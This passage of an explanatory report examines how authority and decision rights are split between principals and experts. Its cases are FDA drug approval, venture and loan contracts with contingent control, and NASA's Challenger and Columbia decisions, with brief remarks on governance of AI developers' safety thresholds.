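Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show how quickly advice gets worse as the conflict grows. The expert can make three distinctions only if the bias is below 1/12, and can't say anything useful if it is above 1/4. These figures are the best case, because the principal could always ignore what the expert says. Jain and Roy also show that outside news can ruin advice. In their main example, a regional manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. If headquarters publishes an accurate demand forecast, the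 manager can make five distinctions about local conditions when the forecast is for weak demand, and none when it is for strong demand. Similarly, if everyone expects a drug agency's reviewers to be more frightened than usual after a scandal, their warnings could become less informative.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared advice with delegation and found that the principal should hand over the decision unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, full freedom beats advice until the bias reaches about 0.29. Dessein also found that keeping a veto after delegating usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

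The finding about vetoes bears on an agency whose leaders can overrule its reviewers. A reviewer who expects the leader to reject anything too strict has a reason to propose something the leader will accept, and the proposal then reveals less about the drug. If leaders overrule reviewers often, the reviewers become only advisers again. Overruling may still be right in some cases, since a leader may know something the reviewers don't, or may be right that they have become too cautious. But it also does harm through what later reviewers leave out of their reports, and nobody will see that harm in the case where the leader first overruled the reviewers.

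Dessein's comparison is about decisions that come in degrees. If the choice is yes or no and the principal has no information of their own, the expert can simply recommend "approve" or "reject". If the principal does best to follow that recommendation, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, the recommendation wasn't worth asking for. The FDA's final decision looks like a yes-or-no choice, but many of the decisions leading up to it are matters of degree, such as how many patients a trial needs and how long to follow them. At an AI developer, the threshold determination is also yes or no, while the strength of the safeguards is a matter of degree. Letting the safety staff only recommend the determination would make little difference if the leadership reliably followed their recommendations, but a leadership that badly wants to release the model may not.

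### Why the best expert is an ally

In this example, a principal who can choose between experts does best to delegate to the one whose preferences are closest to the principal's own. Political scientists call this the ally principle. With the best ceiling in place, the expected loss is about 0.029 at a bias of 0.2, 0.0087 at 0.1 and 0.0023 at 0.05, and it is zero when the expert has no bias.

A biased decision-maker helped in the central-bank model because firms and workers acted on a guess about what the principal would later be tempted to do. In the drug example, nobody acts on such a guess. The principal would choose perfectly if they knew what the expert knows, and a biased expert knows no more than an unbiased one.

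Ball and Gao found an exception. In their model, the expert has to work to learn the facts. Freedom encourages that work, because there is little point in studying a question that somebody else will settle. The principal can encourage it further by banning the middling decision that an uninformed expert would pick, so that an expert who hasn't done the work has to choose something they dislike. If the two parties want the same things, the ban also rules out the decision the principal would prefer without the facts. If the expert is slightly biased, their favourite decisions differ, so banning the expert's favourite harms the principal less. For a range of assumptions about how hard the work is, a slightly biased expert is therefore better than an unbiased one, though the argument doesn't apply to a large bias.

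Real drug approval may also involve some of the central banker's problem. Companies design their trials by guessing what the FDA will accept. If a company submits a weak trial of a promising drug for a fatal disease, approving the drug may be the best option left, and companies that expect this will run more weak trials. A public that prefers moderate standards might then gain from a regulator who is stricter than the public itself. The case for the ally principle is strongest for the part of the regulator's job that involves judging evidence that has already been submitted.

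### Too strict for some diseases, too lax for others

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) tried to assess whether the agency's standard of proof is right. Designers of drug trials usually limit the chance of approving a drug that does nothing (a Type I error) to 2.5 per cent. They then make the trial large enough to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works, since missing one would be a Type II error. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that these numbers came from industries such as manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

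Their alternative is to estimate the harm from each mistake and choose the trial that minimizes the expected harm. They estimated the harm to patients from 2010 national data on the burden of each disease. They counted both the future patients whom the decision would affect and the volunteers who get an ineffective treatment during the trial. The calculation covers 25 of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States.

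Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published the final version under the same title. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best Type I error threshold is between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer it is between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard is too lax. The 2015 paper also gives 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

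A threshold of 25 per cent would let one in four useless drugs through. The justification is that a patient who is certain to die soon loses little by trying a drug that fails and a lot by not getting one that works. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic about useless drugs, since it assumes that they have harmful side effects.

The analysis assumes that each drug either works by a set amount or doesn't work at all, and that the share of drugs in trials that work is fixed. But if the FDA loosened the threshold to 25 per cent, companies would have a reason to test worse drugs, and the best threshold would then be lower, and so stricter, than the one calculated for today's mix. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the ranking of the diseases, which depends mostly on how deadly they are.

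If the ranking is right, the FDA's standard varies too little from one disease to another, and the simple charge that the agency is too cautious is wrong. The FDA has four special programmes that speed up drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions to indicate that the statistical threshold changes. The threshold is only part of the decision, though, and reviewers can make allowances that no published description mentions.

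A ceiling on strictness is a poor remedy for this kind of error because it would help patients with pancreatic cancer but not patients with prostate cancer, who on these figures need a stricter standard. According to He and colleagues, earlier work found that when delegates respond too weakly to the facts, forbidding the middle of the range can help by pushing them towards more extreme choices. But that approach is meant for facts that only the delegate can see. Pancreatic cancer is known to be deadlier than prostate cancer, so Congress or the agency could set different limits for different diseases.

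The FDA has since moved slightly towards more flexible methods. Its draft guidance covers using Bayesian statistics, which combine a trial's results with what people had reason to believe beforehand, to provide the main evidence that a drug works and is safe. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a January post on a statistics blog, noted that the guidance's first proposed approach is to calibrate the trial's design to the Type I error rate, the chance of concluding that a drug works when it doesn't, and called this not encouraging. A company that took this approach would use a new method of calculation under the same standard for how much risk a dying patient should be allowed to take.

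### Deadlines and what they did to safety

Congress had already tried to limit the agency's caution by setting deadlines. Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the agency collect fees from drug companies and hire more reviewers, and in return set review deadlines. Priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a condition that has no good treatment, got six months. Other drugs got twelve, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

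The law changed which mistakes people could see. Carpenter and colleagues note that anyone can observe a missed deadline, and that the punishment for it is certain and quick. The harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear, and even then people may not trace it to the review.

An analysis of 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 gives strong evidence that the deadlines changed when the agency approved drugs. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

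It is much less certain whether the rush made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved close to a deadline had more safety problems later, which led to a dispute with the FDA over the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*, the corrected figures showed severe problems in 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. "Severe" meant that the drug left the market or received a black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on its label. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of these warnings and said that the FDA had missed many. The percentages represent only about thirteen drugs in the first group and eleven in the second, so a few missed warnings could noticeably change them.

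The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. One possible cause, suggested by records of the FDA's advisory committees, is that discussion of labels and risks at the end of a review was cut short.

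Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and that its data contained clear errors. With cleaner data and more controls, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". One omitted explanation is that a drug may still be under review near the deadline because it raised harder questions, and would have caused more trouble however long the FDA took. Nardinelli was an FDA official, and Carpenter had a published finding to defend, so neither side was neutral. The rush before deadlines looks well established. The harm is plausible, but the evidence for it rests on few cases and on disputed choices about which to count.

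Even if the harm is real, it may not show that the deadlines were a mistake. A deadline is roughly a ceiling on caution, measured in months. The comparison is inexact because an agency that runs out of time can still refuse the drug, and the study of timing left out drugs that the FDA never approved. In the worked example, only drugs decided at the ceiling get too lax a review, so a researcher would find harm only among those drugs, even though the ceiling is an improvement overall. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could bring a net benefit if they speed up decisions enough. Testing this would require an estimate of how many patients got a useful drug sooner because of a deadline, which is much harder than counting warnings and withdrawals.

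## Start-up finance and loans: control that shifts when things go wrong

Investors in young companies, and banks that lend to established ones, usually leave the founder or the managers in charge while the business does well. They gain power over it when an agreed, observable event occurs, such as a fall in profits below a stated level. This contingent control differs from the standing authority of a central bank, which sets interest rates in calm years and in crises, and of the FDA, which reviews every new drug. This report calls the founder the principal, because the founder would otherwise decide, and the investor the delegate, though finance textbooks often call the investor the principal.

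### Owning the leftover decisions

The idea grew out of a theory of what ownership means when contracts are incomplete. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define ownership as having the residual rights of control, the power to decide everything about an asset that no contract has given away. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover another run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do it.

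The publisher and the printer will probably agree on the extra run, because both can gain from it. Grossman and Hart assume that such bargaining costs nothing and always ends in the efficient choice. Ownership still affects how the two divide the gain, since a printer who owns the press can refuse to run it and so ask for more. Each side foresees this when deciding how much effort and money to put into the relationship. If the publisher bought the press, the publisher would have more reason to invest and the printer would have less. The publisher couldn't fix this by promising to interfere only when useful, because residual rights are the powers that the contract doesn't specify.

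*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats the owner's power as only the right to exclude others from the asset. Its example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one very rich customer. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that will be worth 240 to the customer. They cannot write a contract about this beforehand, so everyone whose cooperation is needed takes an equal share of the 240 afterwards.

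If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to share with both the skipper and the customer. The chef would get only 80, which is too little to make learning the cuisine worthwhile. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef doesn't have to share with the skipper, who is easy to replace, and gets 120. The chef would also get 120 by owning the yacht. Now suppose the skipper could add another 240 by spending 100 on learning the history of the local islands. Both the chef and the skipper would then invest only if the customer owned the yacht. The customer is the best owner, despite investing nothing, because neither of the others can do without the customer.

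Moving a decision right has a drawback even when the new holder uses it well, because whoever loses it has less reason to make an effort beforehand.

### A founder, an investor and a bad year

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) studied a founder who has a project but no money and an investor who can pay for it. The investor cares only about money. The founder also gets private benefits that cannot be transferred to anyone else, such as the satisfaction of running the business or a better reputation.

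*Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003) summarises their model. In it, both parties eventually learn how good the project is, but neither can prove it to an outsider, and the later decision is too complicated to describe in advance. A contract therefore cannot simply require the founder to close a bad business. It can, however, give control to one party or the other depending on a public signal that tends to go with the project's quality, such as short-term profit.

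In a simple example, the only decision is whether to continue or close the business. Good and bad times are equally likely, all the money goes to the investor, and the investor will put money in only if they expect at least 75 back.

| | Money if the business continues | Founder's private benefit if it continues | Total if it continues | Money if it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 80 | 40 | 120 | 90 |
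| Bad times | 20 | 40 | 60 | 90 |

Continuing in good times and closing in bad ones is best for the two of them together and gives an average total of 105.

If the founder always decides, the business continues in good times and the investor gets 80. In bad times the founder still wants to continue, because closing would lose the private benefit of 40. The investor can pay the founder 40 to close, and keeps 50 of the 90. The investor therefore expects 65, the average of 80 and 50, and refuses to invest, so the project never starts even though the decisions would have been efficient. A founder who bargained harder would leave the investor with even less.

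If the investor always decides, the business closes in bad times, which is right. It also closes in good times, because closing yields 90 in money and continuing yields only 80. This destroys 120 of value to obtain 90. The founder would pay the investor the missing 10 to keep the business open, but has no money. Under the Coase theorem, economists would normally expect people who can bargain freely to reach the efficient decision, whoever has the right to make it. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, points out that the founder's lack of wealth prevents this bargain, and was presumably also why the founder approached an investor.

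Under contingent control, the founder decides when the signal is good and the investor decides when it is bad. If the signal is always right, the investor gets 80 in good times and 90 in bad times.

| Who decides | Investor expects | Founder expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder always | 65 | 40 | 105 |
| Investor always | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Founder in good times, investor in bad | 85 | 20 | 105 |

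Only contingent control both satisfies the investor and avoids waste. But the best arrangement depends on how much the investor needs. An investor who needed only 60 could leave the founder in charge throughout, while one who needed 88 would have to insist on permanent control. Vauhkonen calls this a pecking order, in which founders give up more control as they need more finance.

The assumption that all the money goes to the investor also matters. In *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a comment on Aghion and Bolton's paper, Vauhkonen (2002) showed that their main result holds only under an additional condition. His later paper found that permanent investor control is best in more cases than they argued.

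In the example, the total can also reach 105 without control ever moving. Suppose the investor always decides but owes the founder 11 if the business closes. In good times, closing would leave the investor with 79, so the investor prefers to continue and take 80. In bad times, the investor still closes.

This payment works because the investor would gain little by closing in good times. If continuing in good times earned only 65 in money, the payment would have to be more than 25, and the investor would receive less than 65 on average. Contingent control would still give the investor 77.5. The parties could instead agree to pay the founder on closing only when profits are good, but that would require a reliable signal, just as contingent control does.

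Courts could do something similar after the fact. In start-ups, venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which get paid first if the company closes, while founders and staff hold common shares. Sanga and Talley (2018), in *Fiduciary Obligations in the Presence of Multiple Classes of Stock*, find that common shareholders tend to keep the company going too long and preferred shareholders tend to close it too soon, the same conflict as in the example. When the preferred shareholders' interests control the decision, the right damages rule can always make that decision efficient.

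### Whether a cleverer contract could replace control

If a payment of 11 can replace a shift in control, perhaps a sufficiently clever contract always could. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that a contract can still be optimal when future events are hard to describe or foresee, as long as people can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs.

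The founder and the investor may not know whether bad times will come from a new rival or a failed product, but they do know that in bad times continuing yields 20 in money and closing yields 90. Without mentioning a rival in the contract, they could agree now on a procedure for reporting which payoffs they face when the time comes, with penalties that make lying unattractive. They would fill in the physical details then.

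The objection is awkward for the theory because its models make the rather odd assumption that people can calculate how ownership will affect their future payoffs but can't use that calculation in a contract. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, calls this a tension between rationality and the cost of writing contracts.

Maskin and Tirole's result holds very generally if the parties can commit not to renegotiate the contract. If they can renegotiate, it still holds when they are averse to risk. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, replied with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, still objected to the theory's foundations, but he called its insights about ownership valuable and did not dispute them.

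Hart later looked for a different explanation in psychology. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, notes that the original theory did not explicitly explain why contracts are incomplete, and that Hart's papers on "reference points" tried to supply an explanation. According to a textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku, the idea is that people judge what they get against what the contract led them to expect. A seller who feels cheated by the price may deliberately deliver worse goods, so a simple contract with a fixed price can be better than one that adjusts to every event. Hart also found this kind of behaviour in experiments.

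According to the same supplement, nobody sees procedures like Maskin and Tirole's in the real economy. That doesn't refute their logic, but investors still need something they can use. Tirole argues that a theory of complete contracts could also explain authority and ownership, so the practical advice about who should decide may hold even if the original reason for it does not.

### What venture investors write into their contracts

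Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, compared the theory with real contracts. Hart, who summarised their early results, reports that they studied 213 investments in 119 companies by fourteen venture capital partnerships. Most of the companies were in information technology and software.

The contracts treated rights to money, votes, board seats and liquidation separately, so a founder could have a large share of the profits and little control, or the reverse. Many of these rights depended on performance. The investors might gain control of the board if the company's earnings before interest and tax, or its net worth, fell below a set level. A founder might receive a larger share of the returns if the FDA approved the company's product.

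When a company did badly, the investors got full control. As it did better, the founder kept or gained more control, and when it did very well, the investors gave up most of their control but kept their claim on the money. The investors also had less control in later financing rounds. This fits the pecking order, because a company close to finishing its product needs less money relative to its likely profits.

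Hart noticed that the theory doesn't require control to move when things go badly. A founder who was ideal for inventing a product may be the wrong person to run a large company, and may refuse to leave because of the private benefits. In that case, the investor should take over after success. Kaplan and Stromberg did not find this pattern. Hart suggests that the theory leaves out effort, since a founder has little reason to work for a success that will lose them their job. In Yerramilli's (2011) model, which is built around this incentive, it is never best to leave the manager in charge after a bad signal.

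In practice, control also shifted gradually, whereas in Aghion and Bolton's model it all transfers at once. According to Vauhkonen, in more than a fifth of the financings in Kaplan and Stromberg's data, neither the founders nor the investors had full voting control. He proposes that the founder decide after a good signal, the investor decide after a bad one, and the two share control after an intermediate one.

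Sharing control usually works badly in theory because either side can bring the company to a standstill. In Vauhkonen's version, when the two sides disagree, one is chosen at random to decide. He suggests that a neutral board member with the deciding vote could have much the same effect, because nobody can predict whose side that person will take. In the simple example, even if a coin toss decides who has control, the investor gets 77.5 and the total is 97.5. This is enough to fund the project and wastes less than permanent investor control. A perfect signal adds only 7.5 to each figure.

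Kaplan and Stromberg judged that the contracts fitted the theories of Aghion and Bolton and of Dewatripont and Tirole better than the others they considered. They also found the contracts consistent with screening theories, in which investors use harsh terms to find out which founders expect to succeed. A founder who is sure of meeting a profit target loses little by agreeing to step down if the company misses it. Investors could therefore include the same clause to improve a later decision or to select a better founder. The text of the contract does not show which purpose they had, or whether they decided well once they had control.

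### What lenders do after a broken covenant

Loans give better evidence of what happens after control moves. A bank usually requires a borrower to agree to covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a given multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, the bank can demand immediate repayment even if the borrower has not missed a payment, as Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* explains.

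Banks rarely carry out this threat. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018) write in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* that most violations lead to a new contract in which the borrower makes concessions. The managers keep the legal right to run the company, but they have to run it in a way the bank will accept.

Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment*, tested whether this shift in control changes what companies do. Companies that break covenants are often in trouble and might have cut their spending anyway, so Chava and Roberts used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a cut-off. Companies just below and just above the permitted limit should be nearly identical, except that only those above it have broken the covenant. They found that investment in buildings and equipment fell sharply after a violation. The fall was concentrated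 among companies with relatively severe conflicts of interest and gaps in information, where the theory predicts that moving control should matter most.

The method compares companies close to the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about those far beyond it. It also assumes that managers cannot choose which side of the cut-off their company falls on, but managers who can adjust their accounts have some ability to do so. A fall in investment is not obviously an improvement, since a frightened bank might stop good projects as well as bad ones.

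Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, searched the regulatory filings of all US public companies outside finance from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10 and 20 per cent reported a violation in any given year. After a violation, companies bought fewer other businesses, invested less, reduced their debt, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often. In an earlier version of the paper, Nini and colleagues reported that more of these companies also restructured or hired turnaround specialists.

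Over the two years after a violation, a company's debt relative to its assets typically fell from about the 70th to the 45th percentile of that company's own range.

The companies' operating results and share prices then improved, and Nini and colleagues concluded that the lenders' actions raised the value of the average company that broke a covenant. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that behaviour changed. Companies tend to break covenants after unusually bad results, so some recovery would follow even if the lender did nothing. Lenders could also have harmed many companies even if the average value rose.

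Evidence on which parts of a company shrink makes the favourable reading more plausible. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* uses US Census Bureau data on individual workplaces to show that, after a violation, companies cut jobs and investment and closed sites mainly outside their core businesses and where productivity was lower. The cuts were concentrated where managers' interests diverged most from shareholders', and where the main lenders had experience in the industry. This pattern suggests that lenders weren't simply collecting cash wherever they could find it. The link with lenders' industry experience also suggests that the new decision-maker's knowledge matters as well as their caution.

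Early research had suggested that violations cost shareholders money. Both findings could be true if shareholders lose money to fees and stricter loan terms but gain when the lender stops some wasteful spending. Neither finding includes the harm to workers who lose their jobs, because those workers are not parties to the loan.

### What makes a trigger reliable

The person who may lose control often produces the evidence that decides whether they lose it. A company's managers prepare its accounts, so they may be able to make a poor year look acceptable. Hart describes the reverse danger when success triggers the transfer of control. A founder who expects to lose the company after a good year could waste money to make the year look bad. The trigger should therefore depend on something an outsider can verify and the person in charge cannot easily change. It also helps if that person has other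 reasons to want the result that lets them keep control.

The trigger must also be accurate. In the worked example, a false alarm in good times gives control to the investor, who closes a healthy business. The total falls by 30, but the investor gains 10. If the signal misses a bad year, the founder stays in charge and the investor must pay 40 to close the business. Yerramilli calls this the main drawback of contingent control, because a manager with misleadingly good results can refuse to close until the investor pays.

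If there are no false alarms, the investor in the example will still fund the project as long as the signal catches at least half of the bad years. If the founder and the investor cannot bargain at all, the signal has to catch about 71 per cent of them. Founders lose from false alarms and investors lose from misses, so each has a reason to argue for a trigger that errs in their own favour. Lenders can accept a sensitive trigger because they can waive a violation that turns out to be harmless.

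An accurate signal can still come too late. Suppose the accounts arrive a year after the trouble starts, when closing recovers only 60 instead of 90. Closing is then no better for the two parties together than continuing, and the investor expects only 70. The investor refuses to fund the project, even though the trigger always identifies bad times correctly. A signal is therefore better judged by how much the new decision-maker can still save when it arrives.

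Whoever receives control must also want to use it. Ippolito (2007), in *Preferred Stock in Venture Capital Financing*, considers an investor who threatens to close a company if the founder performs poorly. If the company's assets are worth little to anyone else, closing it would cause a loss, so the investor negotiates new terms instead. The founder can foresee this, so the threat loses much of its force. This is the flood-plain problem with the investor in the government's position. Ippolito finds that preferred shares which convert automatically into common shares reduce the problem considerably, partly because they pay the investor first if the company closes.

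Renegotiation is sometimes useful. In the worked example, it lets the investor correct for a missed signal by paying the founder to close. Waiving a harmless violation also benefits both the lender and the borrower. If the waiver proves to be a mistake, the lender and the shareholders bear much of the loss.

The capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies are also triggers, but they shift control only if crossing one gives the decision to someone else. Outsiders would have to be able to check the tests, and the results would have to be available before the developer released the model. Renegotiation would be more dangerous than in a loan, because if a developer and its overseer agreed to waive a threshold, many of the people at risk would have had no say.

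## NASA: who decides when others hold the information

Inside a large organisation, control over a decision can shift without a signed clause like the one that lets a bank take charge after a broken covenant. This happens because the person entitled to decide often knows less than the people who report to them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 showed NASA, the American space agency, how widely the two can diverge.

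### Approving what one cannot judge

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project or none. The possible projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick a project at random. The superior has a chance E of finding out what the projects are worth and the subordinate has a chance e, and each can raise their own chance by working harder.

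A superior who finds out picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. A superior who doesn't find out approves the subordinate's proposal, because it is better on average than doing nothing. So the subordinate really decides whenever they are informed and the superior is not:

subordinate's real authority = (1 − E) × e

If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, the subordinate decides in 81 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and the superior in 10 per cent, even though the superior has formal authority over all of them. In the other 9 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

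With these chances, giving the subordinate formal authority would change the outcome only in the 9 per cent of cases where both superior and subordinate are informed, and then only if they disagree.

A superior can regain real authority by investigating more, but this discourages the subordinate, who gains less from finding a good project if the superior is likely to overrule them. Suppose the superior's chance of being informed, E, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the subordinate's chance, e, always equals 1 − E. Then e falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance that neither is informed rises from 9 to 25 per cent.

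Whether the extra checking helps the superior depends on how closely the two agree. If the subordinate's favourite project is worth 90 per cent as much to the superior as the superior's own favourite, the checking lowers the superior's expected result from about 83 to 73 per cent of the best possible. If it is worth half as much, the checking raises the expected result from about 51 to 63 per cent. These figures do not account for the superior's extra work.

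The superior could encourage the subordinate more by giving up the formal right to decide, but could then no longer overrule the subordinate, even when the superior knew better. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the subordinate, decisions on which they trust the subordinate, and decisions in new fields where they have little experience.

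This trade-off applies when the subordinate is looking for something nobody has found yet. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with a tax audit, where both sides know beforehand what counts as cheating and more checking makes people behave better. Safety work includes both kinds of task. Checking that a technician carried out a required inspection is like an audit, but an engineer looking for an unknown fault needs a reason to keep looking.

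A superior who hasn't investigated a proposal can still use formal authority well if whoever wants to go ahead has to prove that it is safe. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the subordinate's proposal never harms the superior, so an uninformed superior can simply approve it. But they note that if some proposals would be harmful, and the subordinate can provide evidence the superior can check, the superior can withhold approval until that evidence rules out the harm.

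### The night before Challenger

NASA's launch procedure required contractors to certify in writing before every shuttle flight that their parts were ready. Approvals were then supposed to pass upward through NASA, from project managers at the space centres to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and then to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight.

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, which used ring-shaped seals called O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints between booster sections. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that since 1982 NASA had classed these seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal eroded in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight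 Center, waived it six times in a row. Moore and Aldrich didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

On 27 January 1986, the afternoon before Challenger was due to fly, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature would fall far below freezing overnight. They feared that cold seals would stiffen and close the joints too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a telephone conference with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

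The evidence was suggestive but thin. The worst leak of soot past a seal had occurred on the flight at 53 degrees, but a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75 degrees. When somebody on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get more data on how well the seals sprang back.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so for the moment Thiokol had an effective veto. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning and complained that, on the eve of a launch, they were inventing a new launch rule that might ground the shuttle until April.

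Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said the company had to make a management decision, and asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. When the call resumed at about eleven o'clock, Thiokol recommended launching, and nobody on the line objected. Challenger broke apart soon after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

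| | What they knew that night | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The test and flight data, and their own doubts | Advise their managers |
| Thiokol's managers | The same data, and that their engineers objected | Block the launch in practice by recommending against it |
| Marshall's project managers | The data and Thiokol's first recommendation, but not what was said in the private discussion | Pass the dispute upward, or treat it as settled |
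| Aldrich and Moore | Nothing about the objection | Stop the launch |

In the formula, E was close to zero for Aldrich and Moore on this question, so real authority lay with managers below them rather than with the engineers, who knew the most about the seals. In the model, the subordinate's recommendation goes straight to the superior, but at NASA it had to pass through several managers. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, told the commission that the decision not to take the matter to Aldrich was his. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that the seals were a matter for his own level, and that his level had resolved it without breaking any launch rule.

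Aghion and Tirole's model suggests when a subordinate will withhold information that would help a superior investigate. A subordinate with a 90 per cent chance of finding their own favourite project does better by keeping quiet, unless the superior's choice would give them at least 90 per cent of what they would get from that project. Mulloy was confident in the seals and worried about delay, which fits this pattern, but he may have thought that the problem was routine. Aldrich could have remained unaware of the problem even if Mulloy hid nothing. Aldrich testified that the booster project had never classed erosion of the seals as an anomaly, so it did not enter the log that would have brought it to his office.

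The burden of proof had also been reversed. Normally the contractor had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he noticed the change only some days later. Such proof was impossible. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Inconclusive data that would normally have stopped the launch therefore allowed it.

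The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. This conclusion calls for some caution, because officials who say after a disaster that they would have stopped it have a strong motive to believe it, and Marshall's own specialists had seen the engineers' charts and were not persuaded. But Hardy said during the call, before anyone knew the outcome, that he would respect a contractor's refusal, which makes it easier to believe that the officials above him would have done so too.

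### Columbia and an authority outside the programme

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. According to NASA, debris had struck the front edge of the shuttle's left wing during its ascent. PBS (2003) reported that the investigating board identified the debris as foam and criticised NASA for having no system of checks and balances and no independent safety programme. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte in Warwick's report for the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

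The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost.

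If the authority had held these powers in 1986, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on his own, and the booster project could not have decided alone to classify erosion in a way that kept it out of the anomaly log. The authority would also have had less reason than Mulloy to worry about delaying the launch until April.

An independent body that isn't responsible for schedule or cost doesn't suffer when it grounds a shuttle needlessly, so it may become stricter than NASA or Congress would want, much as critics say the FDA is too strict. If the programme's engineers expect somebody else to classify everything they find, they may also search less hard for faults, as subordinates do in Aghion and Tirole's model.

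The board treated the authority as a longer-term reform. NASA needed only a detailed plan for it before the shuttles could fly again, and was then to report its progress to Congress every year. The agency's head, Sean O'Keefe, promised to carry out all the recommendations.

NASA reported in a March 2004 plan that its new Engineering and Safety Center was already providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. In the model's terms, such a centre raises E, the chance that the people at the top know enough to judge, and gives them a source of information besides the managers whose work it reviews. But unless the centre also has the sole power to grant waivers, the programme can still decide to fly with a fault the centre has reported. The board wanted an authority with both the knowledge and the right to refuse.

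### People who keep authority when it costs them

Superiors may keep a decision even when they would gain by delegating it. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested Aghion and Tirole's model using a computer game played by 504 people, mostly students in Zurich.

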